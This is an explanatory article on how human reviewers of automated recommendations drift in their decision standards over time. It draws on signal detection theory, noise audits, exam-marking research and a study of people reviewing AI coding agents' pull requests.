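# Reviewer drift in human oversight of automated decisions, and how agreement checks detect and correct it

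## What a reviewer of automated decisions does, and what drift means

In many organisations, a computer system recommends a decision and a person settles it before it takes effect. Banks do this with loan applications, and welfare agencies do it with claims. A reviewer is the person who confirms, changes or overrides the recommendation. Other fields use the terms rater, marker, observer or annotator. An override is a reviewer's decision that departs from the recommendation. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, describes such oversight as a commonly proposed safeguard against harmful or unfair outputs. The EDPS (2025), which supervises data protection in the EU's institutions, calls human involvement "effective" only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes.

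Reviewer drift is a change over time in how one reviewer decides equivalent cases. When it happens, a claimant's result comes to depend on who reviews the file and when. Teams look for drift by blind re-scoring, in which someone decides a past case again without seeing the earlier decision or who made it. They try to correct it in calibration sessions, where reviewers decide the same cases separately, then compare and discuss their decisions. Few researchers have followed reviewers of AI output over months, so much of the evidence comes from exam marking, medicine and other work in which people judge one case after another.

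### One claim, from recommendation to record

At a hypothetical benefits agency, a system reads each incoming claim and recommends either paying it or holding it for investigation. One of six reviewers then makes the decision. At the start, each reviewer holds 20% of the claims she sees.

A cleaner claims housing support. The system compares her declared earnings with her employer's payroll data, finds a gap of £400 in March, and recommends a hold. The reviewer sees the recommendation before the file. Confirming it out of habit would be automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. Instead, she opens the payslips and finds that the employer paid February's overtime a month late, which explains all but £60 of the gap. The agency's rule is to hold a claim when there is reasonable doubt about income, but it gives no figure. She decides that £60 is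 too little to justify a hold, overrides the system and pays the claim. The agency's database stores the recommendation, her decision, her name, the time and a one-line reason.

Nobody reading that entry later can tell how close she came to holding the claim. In October she might hold the same file over the same £60, and the new entry would look just as ordinary.

A reviewer's decision boundary is the point at which she switches from one decision to the other as the evidence in a case grows stronger. Severity is how readily she gives the stricter decision, compared with others who see the same cases, so a reviewer who holds claims on weaker evidence is more severe. Drift is a change in a reviewer's severity over time. *A latent scale model to minimize subjectivity*, a paper on scoring lawn grass for quality, similarly describes raters as having thresholds along a scale, which can shift towards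 leniency or severity. It adds that many fields treat each rater's severity as constant, and that this may not be true of turf.

The system's recommendation is itself evidence. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) analyzes decisions by a person aided by a system that sorts items into two classes. That person does best with two criteria, a lower one when the system has raised an alert and a higher one when it has not. A reviewer at the agency should therefore need less evidence of her own to hold a claim that comes with a hold recommendation than one marked for payment.

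### Moving the bar, or telling cases apart less well

Suppose that after six months one reviewer holds 27% of her claims, and the claims are of the same kind as before. She may now be holding claims on weaker evidence, or she may have become worse at telling claims that deserve a hold from those that deserve payment. Either change could produce the same hold rate.

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people pick out a signal from its background, measures each of these changes separately. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses the simplest version, in which each claim is a point on a scale of how suspicious it looks to the reviewer. Sound claims form one bell curve, and unsound claims form a second curve of the same width higher on the scale. The distance between the peaks, in standard deviations, is the reviewer's sensitivity,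 written d′. At d′ = 0 she cannot tell the two kinds of claim apart. Her criterion, or bar, is the point on the scale where she starts to hold claims. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory directly to people who must spot inaccurate or unfair outputs.

Suppose 150 of every 1,000 claims at the agency are unsound, and the reviewer starts with d′ = 2 and a bar at which she holds 200 of every 1,000. The table shows her results at the start and after each kind of change.

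| | Unsound claims held (of 150) | Sound claims held (of 850) | Total held | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 115 | 85 | 200 | 120 |
| She lowers the bar by a third of a standard deviation | 128 | 145 | 273 | 167 |
| Her d′ falls from 2 to 1 | 88 | 185 | 273 | 247 |

In the last case, her bar stays the same distance from the midpoint between the two curves, but the curves are closer together. With the lower bar, she catches more unsound claims than before but also holds 60 more sound ones. With the lower d′, she catches fewer unsound claims and holds 100 more sound ones. Discussing where the line lies might help with the bar, but it would probably do little for a reviewer whose d′ has fallen because she has stopped reading payslips.

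A bar also implies a judgement about how much worse a wrong payment is than a wrong hold. To minimise the total harm from mistakes, a reviewer should hold a claim when the evidence favours "unsound" over "sound" by more than a certain ratio. That ratio is the odds that a claim is sound (850 to 150), multiplied by the harm of a wrong hold and divided by the harm of a wrong payment. By this formula, the starting bar makes sense if a wrong payment is about three times as bad as a wrong hold, and the lowered bar makes sense if it is about six times as bad, a doubling that nobody at the agency chose.

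The usual performance measures can miss a change in how much evidence a reviewer requires. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that evaluations of AI-assisted decisions concentrate on accuracy and on how often people agree with the AI, and that neither reveals whether the tool's design has shifted the person's evidence threshold. In a 2011 doctoral thesis on exam marking, *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory*, Park simulated changes in raters' severity and in their discrimination. Changes in severity had only a minimal effect on how accurately examinees were classified, and changes in discrimination had a larger one. The severity result is limited reassurance for the agency, because Park classified examinees with statistical models that estimate how each rater behaves and so can allow for a severe one, whereas a severe reviewer's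 decision goes straight to the claimant.

### Bias, noise and the differences between six people

Six reviewers can also differ from one another. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this kind of variation "noise" in their book *Noise* (2021). In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman, a psychologist, told Nesterak that noise means unwanted variability, especially in an organisation that wants consistent decisions. Executives at one insurance company expected their underwriters' judgements of the same case to vary by about 10%, but they varied by about 55%.

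The book divides noise into types, which strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* summarises. Level noise is variation in people's averages. Given the same 100 claims, one reviewer holds 27 and a colleague holds 21. Pattern noise is variation in how people respond to particular cases. Two reviewers might both hold 20 claims, but one is harder on the self-employed and the other on people who have just moved house. The pattern is stable if those leanings last. Occasion noise is variation within one person, such as a radiologist who reads the same mammogram differently on different days. *(De)Noise* (Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues, 2024) cites a correlation of only 0.61 between pathologists' assessments of the same biopsy sample at different times. A manager who compares only hold rates will see level noise but miss most pattern and occasion noise.

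Drift falls under more than one item on that list. It starts as a difference between occasions, but unlike ordinary occasion noise, it lasts and moves in a consistent direction. If reviewers drift by different amounts, the result after some months is level noise, or stable pattern noise if the drift affects only certain kinds of claim. One changed decision on a re-scored claim is poor evidence of drift, since the pathologists' readings show how much people's judgments vary anyway.

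Noise matters for accuracy because of an identity that Kahneman called "completely trivial" and extremely important:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors around that average. Suppose the six reviewers get the same 100 claims, and a correct reading of the rule produces 20 holds. Three reviewers hold 21 claims each, and the other three hold 27 each. Their errors are +1 and +7, so the bias is 4. Each error differs from that average by 3, so the noise is 3. The mean squared error is (3 × 1² + 3 × 7²) / 6 = 25, which equals the bias squared plus the noise squared, 4² + 3².

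Now let the team reach perfect agreement at 24 holds each. The noise disappears and the error falls only to 16. Had they kept their differences and centred them on 20, with three reviewers at 17 and three at 23, it would have fallen to 9. (Counts are a forgiving measure. A reviewer who holds 20 claims, all of them the wrong ones, scores an error of zero.)

### Drift in a person, drift in a team, and what resembles them

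Team divergence is a growing difference between the decision boundaries of reviewers who should apply the same rule. Collective drift is a shift of all the reviewers' boundaries in the same direction. In the identity, divergence adds noise, and collective drift adds bias if the team started with the right boundary. Agreement within the team stays high during collective drift, so a team that only checks its members against each other will not find it.

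Individual reviewers can drift without moving further apart in their judgments. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, estimated the severity of a group of essay markers in five periods, during which the markers' leaders received feedback and passed it on. The markers' severity drifted towards the mean.

The agency's hold rate may also rise without any change in the reviewers' standards. If an update makes the system recommend more holds, reviewers who confirm its recommendations as often as before will hold more claims. A reviewer may even decide an identical file differently because the system's recommendation has changed. That alone is not drift, because the recommendation is evidence.

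The policy may have changed. If the agency instructs its staff to hold every claim with an unexplained gap above £50, reviewers should move their boundaries immediately, and a reviewer who still pays claims with a £60 gap is wrong, even if consistent. Or the case mix may have changed, meaning the proportions of easy, hard, high-risk and low-risk cases that reach a reviewer. A reviewer whose boundary stays fixed will hold more claims in a month with more unsound ones.

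Researchers studying clinical exams for medical students have run into the same difficulty. *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* points out that all three earlier studies of drift in these exams used observational data and assumed that the examiners had changed. Where examiners seemed to become more lenient as the exam went on, the students may have improved instead.

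### Consistency and correctness

Inter-reviewer agreement is how often different reviewers, working independently, give the same case the same decision. Intra-reviewer agreement is how often one reviewer gives the same case the same decision on two occasions. Intra-reviewer agreement can be high while inter-reviewer agreement is low. Ellgring (1978) remarked of behavioural observation, in *Comment to J. Rojahn*, that one person's observations can be stable over time and still differ from another's.

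Both measure consistency, which has the practical advantage that nobody needs to know the right answer. In what Kahneman and his co-authors call a noise audit, an organisation gives the same realistic case to several people who do the same job and looks at how much their judgements vary. If the judgements vary, the errors must vary too. But agreement doesn't show that the judgements are right. Two reviewers who both pay a claim because of a forged payslip agree with each other and are both wrong.

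Agreement can also rise because people adjust their judgments to suit whoever is checking them. In *Measuring the reliability of observational data* (1973), observers recorded disruptive behaviour while two assessors, each using a different version of the coding rules, measured their reliability. Observers agreed more with the assessor they knew was checking them than with the other, which indicates that they had shifted their criteria towards the known assessor's. When they did not know they were being checked, they agreed substantially less with both assessors.

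A team needs an outside standard to judge whether its decisions are correct. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked 643 people to estimate apartment prices, and could score the estimates for accuracy as well as consistency because the real prices were known. They add that nobody can make meaningful claims about accuracy where a task has no clear ground truth, and benefits claims seldom have one. The usual substitute is an anchor set, a fixed set of cases with reference decisions, which reviewers re-score at intervals to show movement away from the original standard. *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT in the AP® English Literature and Composition* (2007), by Wolfe, Myford and colleagues, describes something similar in an American school exam. A panel of highly experienced markers agreed ratings for a set of benchmark essays, and the ordinary markers then received copies during live scoring.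 A rating counts as correct in such a scheme when it matches the panel's, so the check is only as reliable as the panel's judgment.

### Where the term comes from

Psychologists who trained people to code behaviour were writing about "observer drift" by the early 1970s. The usual practice was to train observers until they were reliable and then trust them. Taplin and Reid (1973), in *Effects of Instructional Set and Experimenter Influence On Observer Reliability*, tested this with 18 students who coded videotapes of mothers and children. Once a student had matched a prepared coding at 70% or better two days in a row, the experimenters told her that training was over and she was now collecting data. Mean agreement with the prepared coding fell from 81% on the last day of training to 65% on the next day. Agreement also fell among students who believed that the experimenters would later check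 a random fifth of their sheets. Students who were told which days would be checked did better on those days than just before and after.

Agreement fell abruptly and then stayed fairly stable, so drift in the original sense did not have to be gradual. Some of the fall may have come from the material rather than the observers. The tape ran in the order of filming, so the material changed along with the conditions, and Taplin and Reid found lower agreement on more complex segments (a correlation of −0.52). Drift is also not inevitable. *Assessing the inter- & intra-reliability of a customised volleyball performance analysis system* reports minimal variation in the coding of matches over nine months.

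Exam researchers define drift statistically. Wolfe, Moulder and Myford (2001), in *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)*, defined it as an interaction between marker and time, so it covers more than growing strictness. For example, a marker may tire or begin to crowd scores into the middle of the scale. In simulated data, their methods detected several of these patterns when the effects were at least moderate in size, but had a better than one-half chance of detecting practice and fatigue effects only when those were very large. Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, studied real marking of the 2002 AP English Literature exam and found that some markers changed in accuracy as scoring progressed, while others changed in how they used the scale.

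Testing organisations still work on the problem. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) study statistics for trend scoring in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, a report from the American testing body ETS. In trend scoring, markers re-score a set of answers from an earlier occasion, and an analyst checks whether the scoring has become more lenient or stricter. An agency uses the same method when it gives its reviewers last spring's claims to review again.

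## Why one reviewer's standard changes over months

A reviewer at the benefits agency who held 20% of her claims in January may hold 14% or 27% in July, although nobody told her to change. Some causes of this shift would make her stricter and others more lenient. One cause, learning the job, usually makes her better at it. Psychologists have tested a few of these causes in controlled experiments, but for others the best evidence comes from field records that fit more than one explanation.

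### The first weeks

The agency's rule gives no figure for reasonable doubt, so a new reviewer has to work one out by deciding claims. In her first week she holds a file because the payroll data show £300 more than the claimant declared. By her fourth week she has seen a dozen employers pay overtime a month late, so she checks the next payslip before deciding. Her hold rate falls and her decisions improve, so no manager should want to undo this drift.

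Barwick, Urajnik and Moore (2012), in *Training and Maintaining System-Wide Reliability in Outcome Management*, found some improvement with time among mental health practitioners in Ontario who used CAFAS, a scale for rating how badly a child's problems interfere with daily life. The practitioners rated written cases when they first qualified, then further cases one and three years later. The researchers compared these ratings with reference ratings by the scale's author and a psychiatrist. The average correlation with the reference rose from 0.956 to 0.971 and then 0.982 for problems at school, but fell from 0.983 to 0.963 and then 0.962 for problems with thinking. Barwick and colleagues suggest that people may drift on problems they seldom meet in their own clients.

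A reviewer's standard can also change early because the reviewer becomes less careful, as may have happened to Taplin and Reid's students the day after their training ended.

In live work it is hard to tell which of these has happened. Casabianca, Lockwood and McCaffrey (2014), in *Trends in Classroom Observation Scores*, studied two years of observers' scores for 458 middle school teachers and note that a trend in such scores can come from changes in the teaching as well as in the observers. The agency has the same difficulty when a new reviewer's hold rate falls in her first month, because she may have learned how employers pay overtime or may simply have stopped checking.

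### Getting used to a system that is usually right

Suppose 4% of the system's payment recommendations are wrong. A reviewer who checks 50 of them in full has about a 13% chance of finding no errors. If she finds none, she may conclude that the system is hardly ever wrong, although an error rate of nearly 6% cannot be ruled out from 50 clean files at the usual 95% confidence level.

She then starts checking fewer files, which makes her mistake harder to correct. She sees 40 payment recommendations a week, and when she checked them all, she found an error or two every week. Now she opens one file in five and finds an error about every three weeks. The system is no more accurate than before, but she sees fewer errors, so she has a reason to open even fewer files. Psychologists use the term habituation for a response that weakens as something keeps recurring.

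However, the reviewer can be right to trust the system more and check less when its error rate has actually fallen. If an update halves the error rate from 4% to 2%, she has to open 50 files on average, instead of 25, to find one error. At ten minutes a file, that takes more than eight hours, and the agency might reasonably prefer her to spend that time on hold recommendations.

A reviewer may confirm more recommendations, read less and write shorter notes either because she has become habituated or because her growing trust in the system is justified. To tell which, her manager needs to know whether the system has become more accurate, and the largest study of the question so far lacks that information.

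### Seven months of code review

Programmers propose changes to a shared project by submitting a "pull request", which another person reviews before the change goes in. AI coding agents, programs that write code with little human help, now submit pull requests too. The reviewer can approve the request, ask for changes, or only leave comments.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from such agents on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They wrote 11,429 reviews in total over about seven months of 2025. The researchers split each person's reviews into an early and a late half, and found that approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the early halves to 36.8% in the late ones. They also sorted the reviews by how many the reviewer had already done and divided them into tenths. The last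 column of the table is what remains after the other two.

| Reviewer's experience | Approved | Changes requested | Comments only |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tenth | 27.9% | 11.2% | 60.9% |
| Fifth tenth | 33.3% | 6.2% | 60.5% |
| Last tenth | 42.4% | 5.6% | 52.0% |

Up to the fifth tenth, the extra approvals replaced requests for changes almost one for one. After that they mostly replaced reviews that had ended in comments without a verdict. The second change is harder to interpret than the first. A reviewer who stops requesting changes has either relaxed her standard or found less to object to, but one who moves from comments to approvals may simply have become readier to commit herself. (Yu and colleagues also give 11.2% and 5.6% as the change-request rates for the early and late halves. This looks like a slip, since their own tenths average about 8.9% and 6.7%.)

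Of the 400 reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% did not change. Half of the reviewers had written 17 reviews or fewer, so a typical reviewer's early half held eight or nine decisions, and a single approval changed her approval rate by about 12 percentage points. One reviewer's shift is therefore very weak evidence that her standard changed. The average shift is much more reliable, because by chance alone about as many reviewers would have become less approving as more approving, but about 208 became more approving and 112 less.

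Reviewers also wrote less. Comments on particular lines of code dropped by 22%, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth to 0.79 in the last, and the number of words in them fell from 18.6 to 13.5. Meanwhile, the median time a submitted pull request waited for review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Yu and colleagues conclude that the reviewers had probably become habituated under a growing workload, and were spending less time on active inspection while pull requests sat in a queue.

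### Did the code get better?

Approvals may instead have risen because the agents wrote better code in July than in January. Their makers updated all four main agents in the study during 2025. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly, and they acknowledge that the rise in approvals would be rational if the agents did improve. They still offer several pieces of evidence for habituation.

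Approval rates for code written by people provide one comparison. In January, reviewers approved 30.7% of the agents' pull requests and 37.8% of human ones in the same projects. By June, they approved the agents' work about 10 points more often than the human work, because the agents' rate had risen and the human rate had fallen to 29.1%. This is good evidence against a general slide into leniency, but the agents' code may have improved while people's did not, which would produce the same pattern. The comparison also uses monthly totals rather than tracking individual reviewers. Although 728 people had reviewed both kinds of code, only 26 had enough agent reviews in both periods for Yu and colleagues to compare each person's earlier and later decisions.

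Among people who had reviewed more than one agent, approvals rose by similar amounts for Copilot, Codex and Devin, between 8.7 and 9.8 points. For Cursor they fell by 10.3 points, but this figure comes from only ten pairings of a reviewer with an agent. Improvement in a single agent should have raised its approvals more than the others', but general progress would also produce similar rises, and the makers were updating all of their agents over the same months. The similarity also rests on only 75 pairings. Across all the repeat reviewers, approvals rose by 9.1 points for Copilot, 3.8 for Devin and 1.8 for Codex, and only Copilot's rise was clearly distinguishable from zero.

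Yu and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of experience from that of time. Improvements in the code should raise approval over time, whereas habituation should raise it as a reviewer completes more reviews. They fitted a separate statistical model to each of 343 reviewers, with the date and the review count as predictors of approval. Approval tended to rise with the review count for 65% of the reviewers and with the date for 46%. This favours habituation, but only weakly, because the two predictors increase together and about 17 reviews per person provide little information to separate their effects.

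Yu and colleagues put the most weight on the comments. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than 10 points wrote about half a comment less per review, while those whose rate hardly moved wrote about as many as before. Yu and colleagues argue that people with justified trust would approve more but inspect as deeply as ever. This does not follow, because a reviewer with good reason to trust an agent also has good reason to read its work less closely. Better code also gives her less to comment on, even if she reads every line. Part of the link between more approvals and fewer comments may also be automatic, since reviewers have to explain a request for changes but not an approval.

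The median size of the pull requests stayed flat, so reviewers were not getting shorter changes to read, but size is a poor indicator of quality. The longer waits are equally ambiguous, because the records include when a review arrived but not how long anyone spent reading.

The reviewers did become more approving, but the study does not establish why. Better code explains most of the pattern about as well as habituation does. Later bug reports on the approved changes would have helped decide between these explanations, as would having the reviewers judge some of January's pull requests again in July. Yu and colleagues recommend that teams rotate reviewers, recheck long unbroken runs of approvals, and show each reviewer her approval rate next to data on later defects. They did not test any of these measures, and only the last could let a reviewer check whether her growing trust was deserved.

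### Judges who came to use a score less

Reliance on a system can also fall. In July 2002, courts across Virginia began using a score that predicted whether a person convicted of a drug, larceny or fraud offence would commit another felony. The state set a cutoff to pick out the 25% at lowest risk, and recommended an alternative to jail or prison for people who scored below it. Judges could ignore the recommendation.

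Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that risk scores affected sentences. Defendants just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But when an alternative to jail or prison was recommended, judges followed the recommendation in only 44% of cases, and they appeared to use the scores less over time. Stevenson and Doleac read this as a sign that judges did not find the scores useful, and they quote one Virginia judge who compared using them to going to a psychic.

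The judges may have had good reason to trust the scores less over time, just as reviewers can have good reason to trust a system more. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the scores reduced reoffending, and their own models explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending, even under ideal conditions. Judges also had aims that the score did not reflect. The score rated young people as high risk, but judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to show leniency to defendants under 23 than to older defendants with the same score and the same recommended sentence.

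It can also be an overreaction. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, cite laboratory experiments in which people who had seen an algorithm make a mistake discounted its forecasts, even though it still outperformed the human alternative. It therefore matters which mistakes people see. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that a judge faces worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for jailing someone who would not have. At the benefits agency the imbalance would probably run the other way, because claimants will complain when the agency wrongly holds their payments but not when it wrongly pays them. The reviewer would hear mainly about the system's bad hold recommendations, and after some months she might override sound ones as well.

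Some professionals give a system's output little weight from the start. Lee and colleagues ran an experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective American university. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application, and the researchers chose at random which of two similarly accurate models supplied it. The models gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants, but showing an officer the higher score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. The university had introduced the scores to help officers decide where to focus, so they carried less authority than a recommendation to pay or hold. The experiment also covered only one admissions year, so it cannot show whether the officers' habits were changing. The result is still a reason not to assume that every reviewer who works with a system will gradually come to agree with it.

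### When problem cases become rare

Over a year, unsound claims may become rarer in a reviewer's queue, perhaps because the agency has started to reject the crudest forgeries before they reach her. She may then begin to judge claims unsound that she would previously have accepted. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, demonstrated this effect in seven experiments.

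In the experiment closest to a reviewer's work, 84 students acted as members of a research ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short proposals. The researchers had used other people's ratings to sort the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical. In one ambiguous proposal, scientists would give people a plant, describe it as a remedy for itching, and record their reactions when it made them itch. For half of the students, a third of the proposals were unethical throughout. For the other half, that share began to fall after the 96th proposal and ended at about 4%. The students who saw fewer unethical proposals over time rejected more of the ambiguous ones at the end than at the start, while the other students did not.

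In experiments by Levari and colleagues, people judged the colour of dots on a range from purple to blue. When blue dots became rare, people called more of the purplish dots blue. They did so even when the researchers warned them that blue dots would become rarer, or asked and paid them to stay consistent. When blue dots became more common, people called fewer of the purplish dots blue. The researchers tried the warnings and payments only with dots, so whether either would help an ethics board is unknown.

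People who search for rare things tend to make the opposite mistake and miss them. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, describe a simulated airport check in which people missed a much larger share of guns and knives when 2% of bags contained one than when 50% did. They suspected that feedback explained why such results differed from those of the 2018 dot study, because participants in many search experiments learn after each answer whether they were right, and the people judging dots had not.

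To test this, they showed 51 people the dots both with and without feedback, and cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10% partway through each round. After the cut, people called fewer dots blue with feedback and more without it. Their ability to tell the colours apart (d′) stayed largely unchanged, so their standard for calling a dot blue had shifted. A second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes gave similar results, except that people who did the round with feedback first kept their cautious standard in the round without it, and their idea of the target did not widen.

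Lyu and colleagues attribute the two directions to what a person can keep track of. Without feedback, she notices only that she is saying "yes" less often, and she may compensate by saying it more readily. With feedback, she notices that most of her mistakes are now false alarms, and she becomes more careful about saying "yes".

At the agency, the response of a reviewer without feedback is the worse of the two. Suppose unsound claims fall from 15% of the queue to 5%. The odds that a claim is sound then rise from under 6:1 to 19:1, so a reviewer who wants to keep the total harm from mistakes low should require more than three times as much evidence before she holds a claim. A reviewer with feedback would require more evidence, though she might overshoot, while one without feedback would require less and hold more sound claims just as unsound ones became scarce.

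Most reviewers of benefit claims are somewhere between the two conditions. They learn the outcomes of only some decisions, weeks later, and those are not a representative sample. The experiments also consisted of hundreds of quick judgments, whereas a reviewer works for months and can look things up. These results show that a change in the cases alone can move a person's standard, but not how far it would move at an agency. Separating a shift in the standard from a change in the cases requires its own statistical methods.

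### Remembered cases, backlogs and lost skill

An experienced reviewer usually judges a file by its resemblance to earlier ones rather than by the wording of the rule. After the cleaner's claim and a few others like it, the agency's reviewer knows that overtime paid late explains most gaps in March, and by summer she pays such claims without opening the payslips. This shortcut works well for the employers in those earlier claims but fails when an employer pays overtime on time, because the same gap then means undeclared income.

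Such shortcuts grow out of the same learning that made her better in her first weeks, which makes them hard for her to question. Nobody else at the agency knows about them, because the one-line reason in the database is still "gap explained". Barwick and colleagues similarly describe drift as raters unintentionally redefining the criteria. They suggest, but did not test, that practitioners who have seen many severely depressed young people may come to underrate milder cases because they compare them with the severe ones. If this is right, reviewers who have seen different cases will also come to disagree more with one another.

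Workload affects a reviewer's decisions more directly. A reviewer with 30 claims to decide in a seven-hour day has 14 minutes for each. With 60 claims she has seven, and checking payslips is the first step she drops. She then decides each claim knowing less about it, so her d′ falls and she relies more on the system's recommendation. This effect should fade once the backlog clears, so a manager can easily distinguish it from habit.

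The longer waits for code review suggest that the reviewers' backlogs were growing. But Yu and colleagues found almost no relation between how long a pull request had waited and whether it was approved (the average correlation was 0.08, which chance could easily produce). If workload was pushing reviewers towards approval, the pull requests that had waited longest should have been the most likely to pass.

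A reviewer can also lose the skill of checking claims without the system. Because the system checks the payroll data on every claim, she may go a year without making that comparison herself. If she gets worse at it, the agency's ordinary records will not show the loss, because she made every decision in them with the system's help. The loss will matter when the system is down or misses a gap that she would once have spotted.

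Unlike a reviewer who has lost the skill, a habituated reviewer can still find the error in a file when asked to look for one. Approval rates and comment counts like those Yu and colleagues collected cannot distinguish the two. The agency could do so by giving reviewers some claims without a recommendation and comparing the results with their performance on similar claims from before the system was introduced. A reminder to check may be enough for a habituated reviewer, but one who has lost the skill needs practice.

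### Where researchers found little drift

Some groups of raters have hardly drifted over several years. Barwick and colleagues followed 315 practitioners trained by a central team. For the total score on the children's scale, their average correlation with the reference ratings was 0.990 when they qualified, 0.989 after one year and 0.986 after three. The part of the scale that changed most was behaviour towards others, where the correlation fell from 0.953 to 0.885 in the first year and then recovered to 0.945. The researchers concluded that practitioners could requalify every two years instead of every year.

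By the third year, 122 of the 315 raters had left the study. They had more education on average than the 193 who stayed. It is hard to say how this affected the result, because losing better-educated raters could make the remaining group look worse, while losing people who had stopped using the scale could make it look better. Unusually, all 315 had completed the one-year exercise, compared with 61% of the 1,889 qualified practitioners in the same organisations who were not in the study. The people in the study were more persistent than their colleagues, and may also have been more careful.

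The choice of statistic is a bigger limitation. A correlation measures whether a rater orders and spaces cases correctly, but not whether she has become stricter on every case. If the reference ratings for three children are 0, 10 and 20, and she gives them 10, 20 and 30, the correlation is a perfect 1, although she has rated every child one level more impaired. The training team would have noticed this at qualification, because practitioners also had to match the reference rating in at least 80% of cases, but the drift figures would not have revealed it.

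The practitioners also knew they were being tested, and the test used written cases. Barwick and colleagues cite earlier work on the same scale in which reliability was 0.90 for written cases and 0.66 for real ones. Their own study is good evidence that people can still apply a standard years after they learned it, but not that they do so in their routine work.

Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019) summarises research by three of the company's staff on tests that several American states used from 2016 to 2018. The researchers compared markers' scores with experts' scores for the same answers. In mathematics, the markers' severity stayed fairly stable across the three years. They became slightly stricter on short answers in English. On essays, they became slightly stricter about some qualities of the writing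 and moderately more lenient about others. The cumulative effect on students' results was less than one point on scales that ran to between 432 and 582 points.

The company was assessing its own work, although a measurement journal published the full study. The total was also small partly because a student's exam result combines many answers. A lenient mark on one can offset a strict mark on another, so the essay markers' drift in opposite directions could cancel out. But a claimant at the agency gets one decision about her rent from one reviewer, and if that reviewer has become stricter since the spring, she bears the full effect.

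## How a team's decision boundaries separate or move together

Some causes of drift affect all six reviewers at the benefits agency at once and tend to move their decision boundaries together. For example, a backlog cuts everyone's time per file, and a fall in unsound claims changes everyone's queue. A cause that affects only one reviewer, such as a chance run of honest employers in her files, moves her boundary away from the others'. The agency needs different checks to detect these two changes, and a simple model shows why.

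### Two bars move apart

Signal detection theory uses separate bell curves for sound and unsound claims. One curve for all claims is enough here, because whether two reviewers agree does not depend on which claims are unsound. Suppose that the claims' risk scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For now, all the reviewers see the same risk in the same file and can differ only in where they set the bar. In January each has her bar at 0.84, so each holds the 20% of claims that score above it.

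By July one reviewer has lowered her bar to 0.52 and holds 30%. Another has raised hers to 1.28 and holds 10%. The other four have not moved theirs. The team still holds 20% on average, so its monthly total looks the same as it did in January.

If the two reviewers whose decision boundaries moved review the same 100 claims, both hold the 10 riskiest and pay the 70 least risky. The other 20 fall between their boundaries, so the stricter reviewer holds all 20 and her colleague pays them.

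Two reviewers who hold 30% and 10% of claims would agree on 66% of claims even if they chose which ones to hold at random. Kappa measures how far their agreement exceeds this chance level. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If these two reviewers agree on 80% of claims, their kappa is about 0.41, because they achieved 14 of the 34 percentage points available above chance.

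Averaging over the whole team would hide most of the problem. Six reviewers make 15 pairs, and the average agreement is 93%, because six pairs still agree on everything and only one pair disagrees on 20% of claims.

### Six bars move together

Suppose instead that all six reviewers lower their bars from 0.84 to 0.52. Any two of them still agree on every claim, so kappa is 1 in both January and July. But the team now holds 30 of every 100 claims, including 10 it would have paid in January. Asking for a second reviewer wouldn't help those 10 claimants, since all six reviewers would hold their claims.

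Perfect agreement assumes that all reviewers see the same risk in a file, and real reviewers don't. If two reviewers' risk scores correlate at 0.9, they disagree on about 10% of claims when both bars are at 0.84, and about 12.5% when both drop to 0.52. Kappa barely changes, from 0.69 to 0.70, so a manager who tracked it every month would see no sign that the team had begun to hold 50% more claims.

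The hold rate rises, but a change in the case mix could also raise it. The agency can detect the shift in the standard itself only by having its reviewers re-score past claims or an anchor set.

### Equal hold rates, different claimants

Pattern noise can also grow when reviewers come to differ in how they weigh evidence of risk. Suppose risk depends on the size of an unexplained income gap and the number of recent address changes, which are unrelated across claims. In January, two reviewers give these factors equal weight. By July, one gives the income gap three times the weight of the address changes, and the other does the reverse. Each still holds the 20% of claims she considers riskiest.

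Out of 100 claims, the two reviewers now agree on holding about 10, and each holds about 10 more that the other pays. The cleaner with the late overtime is more likely to have a claim held by the first reviewer, and a tenant who has moved three times in a year is more likely to have one held by the second. Changing how strict either reviewer is would not make the two agree.

The table compares these changes. In the first and third rows only two reviewers have changed, and in the second all six have.

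| | Team's hold rate | The two reviewers' hold rates | Agreement between them | Claims each decides differently than in January |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars move apart | 20% | 30% and 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Bars move together | 30% | 30% and 30% | 100% | 10% |
| Weights change | 20% | 20% and 20% | 80% | 10% |

Only a comparison with January's decisions detects all three changes. Agreement between colleagues doesn't reveal the second, and individual hold rates don't reveal the third. When agreement has fallen, the direction of the disputes helps identify the cause. If two reviewers have different bars, the same reviewer is stricter in every disputed claim, but if they use different weights, each is stricter in about half of them.

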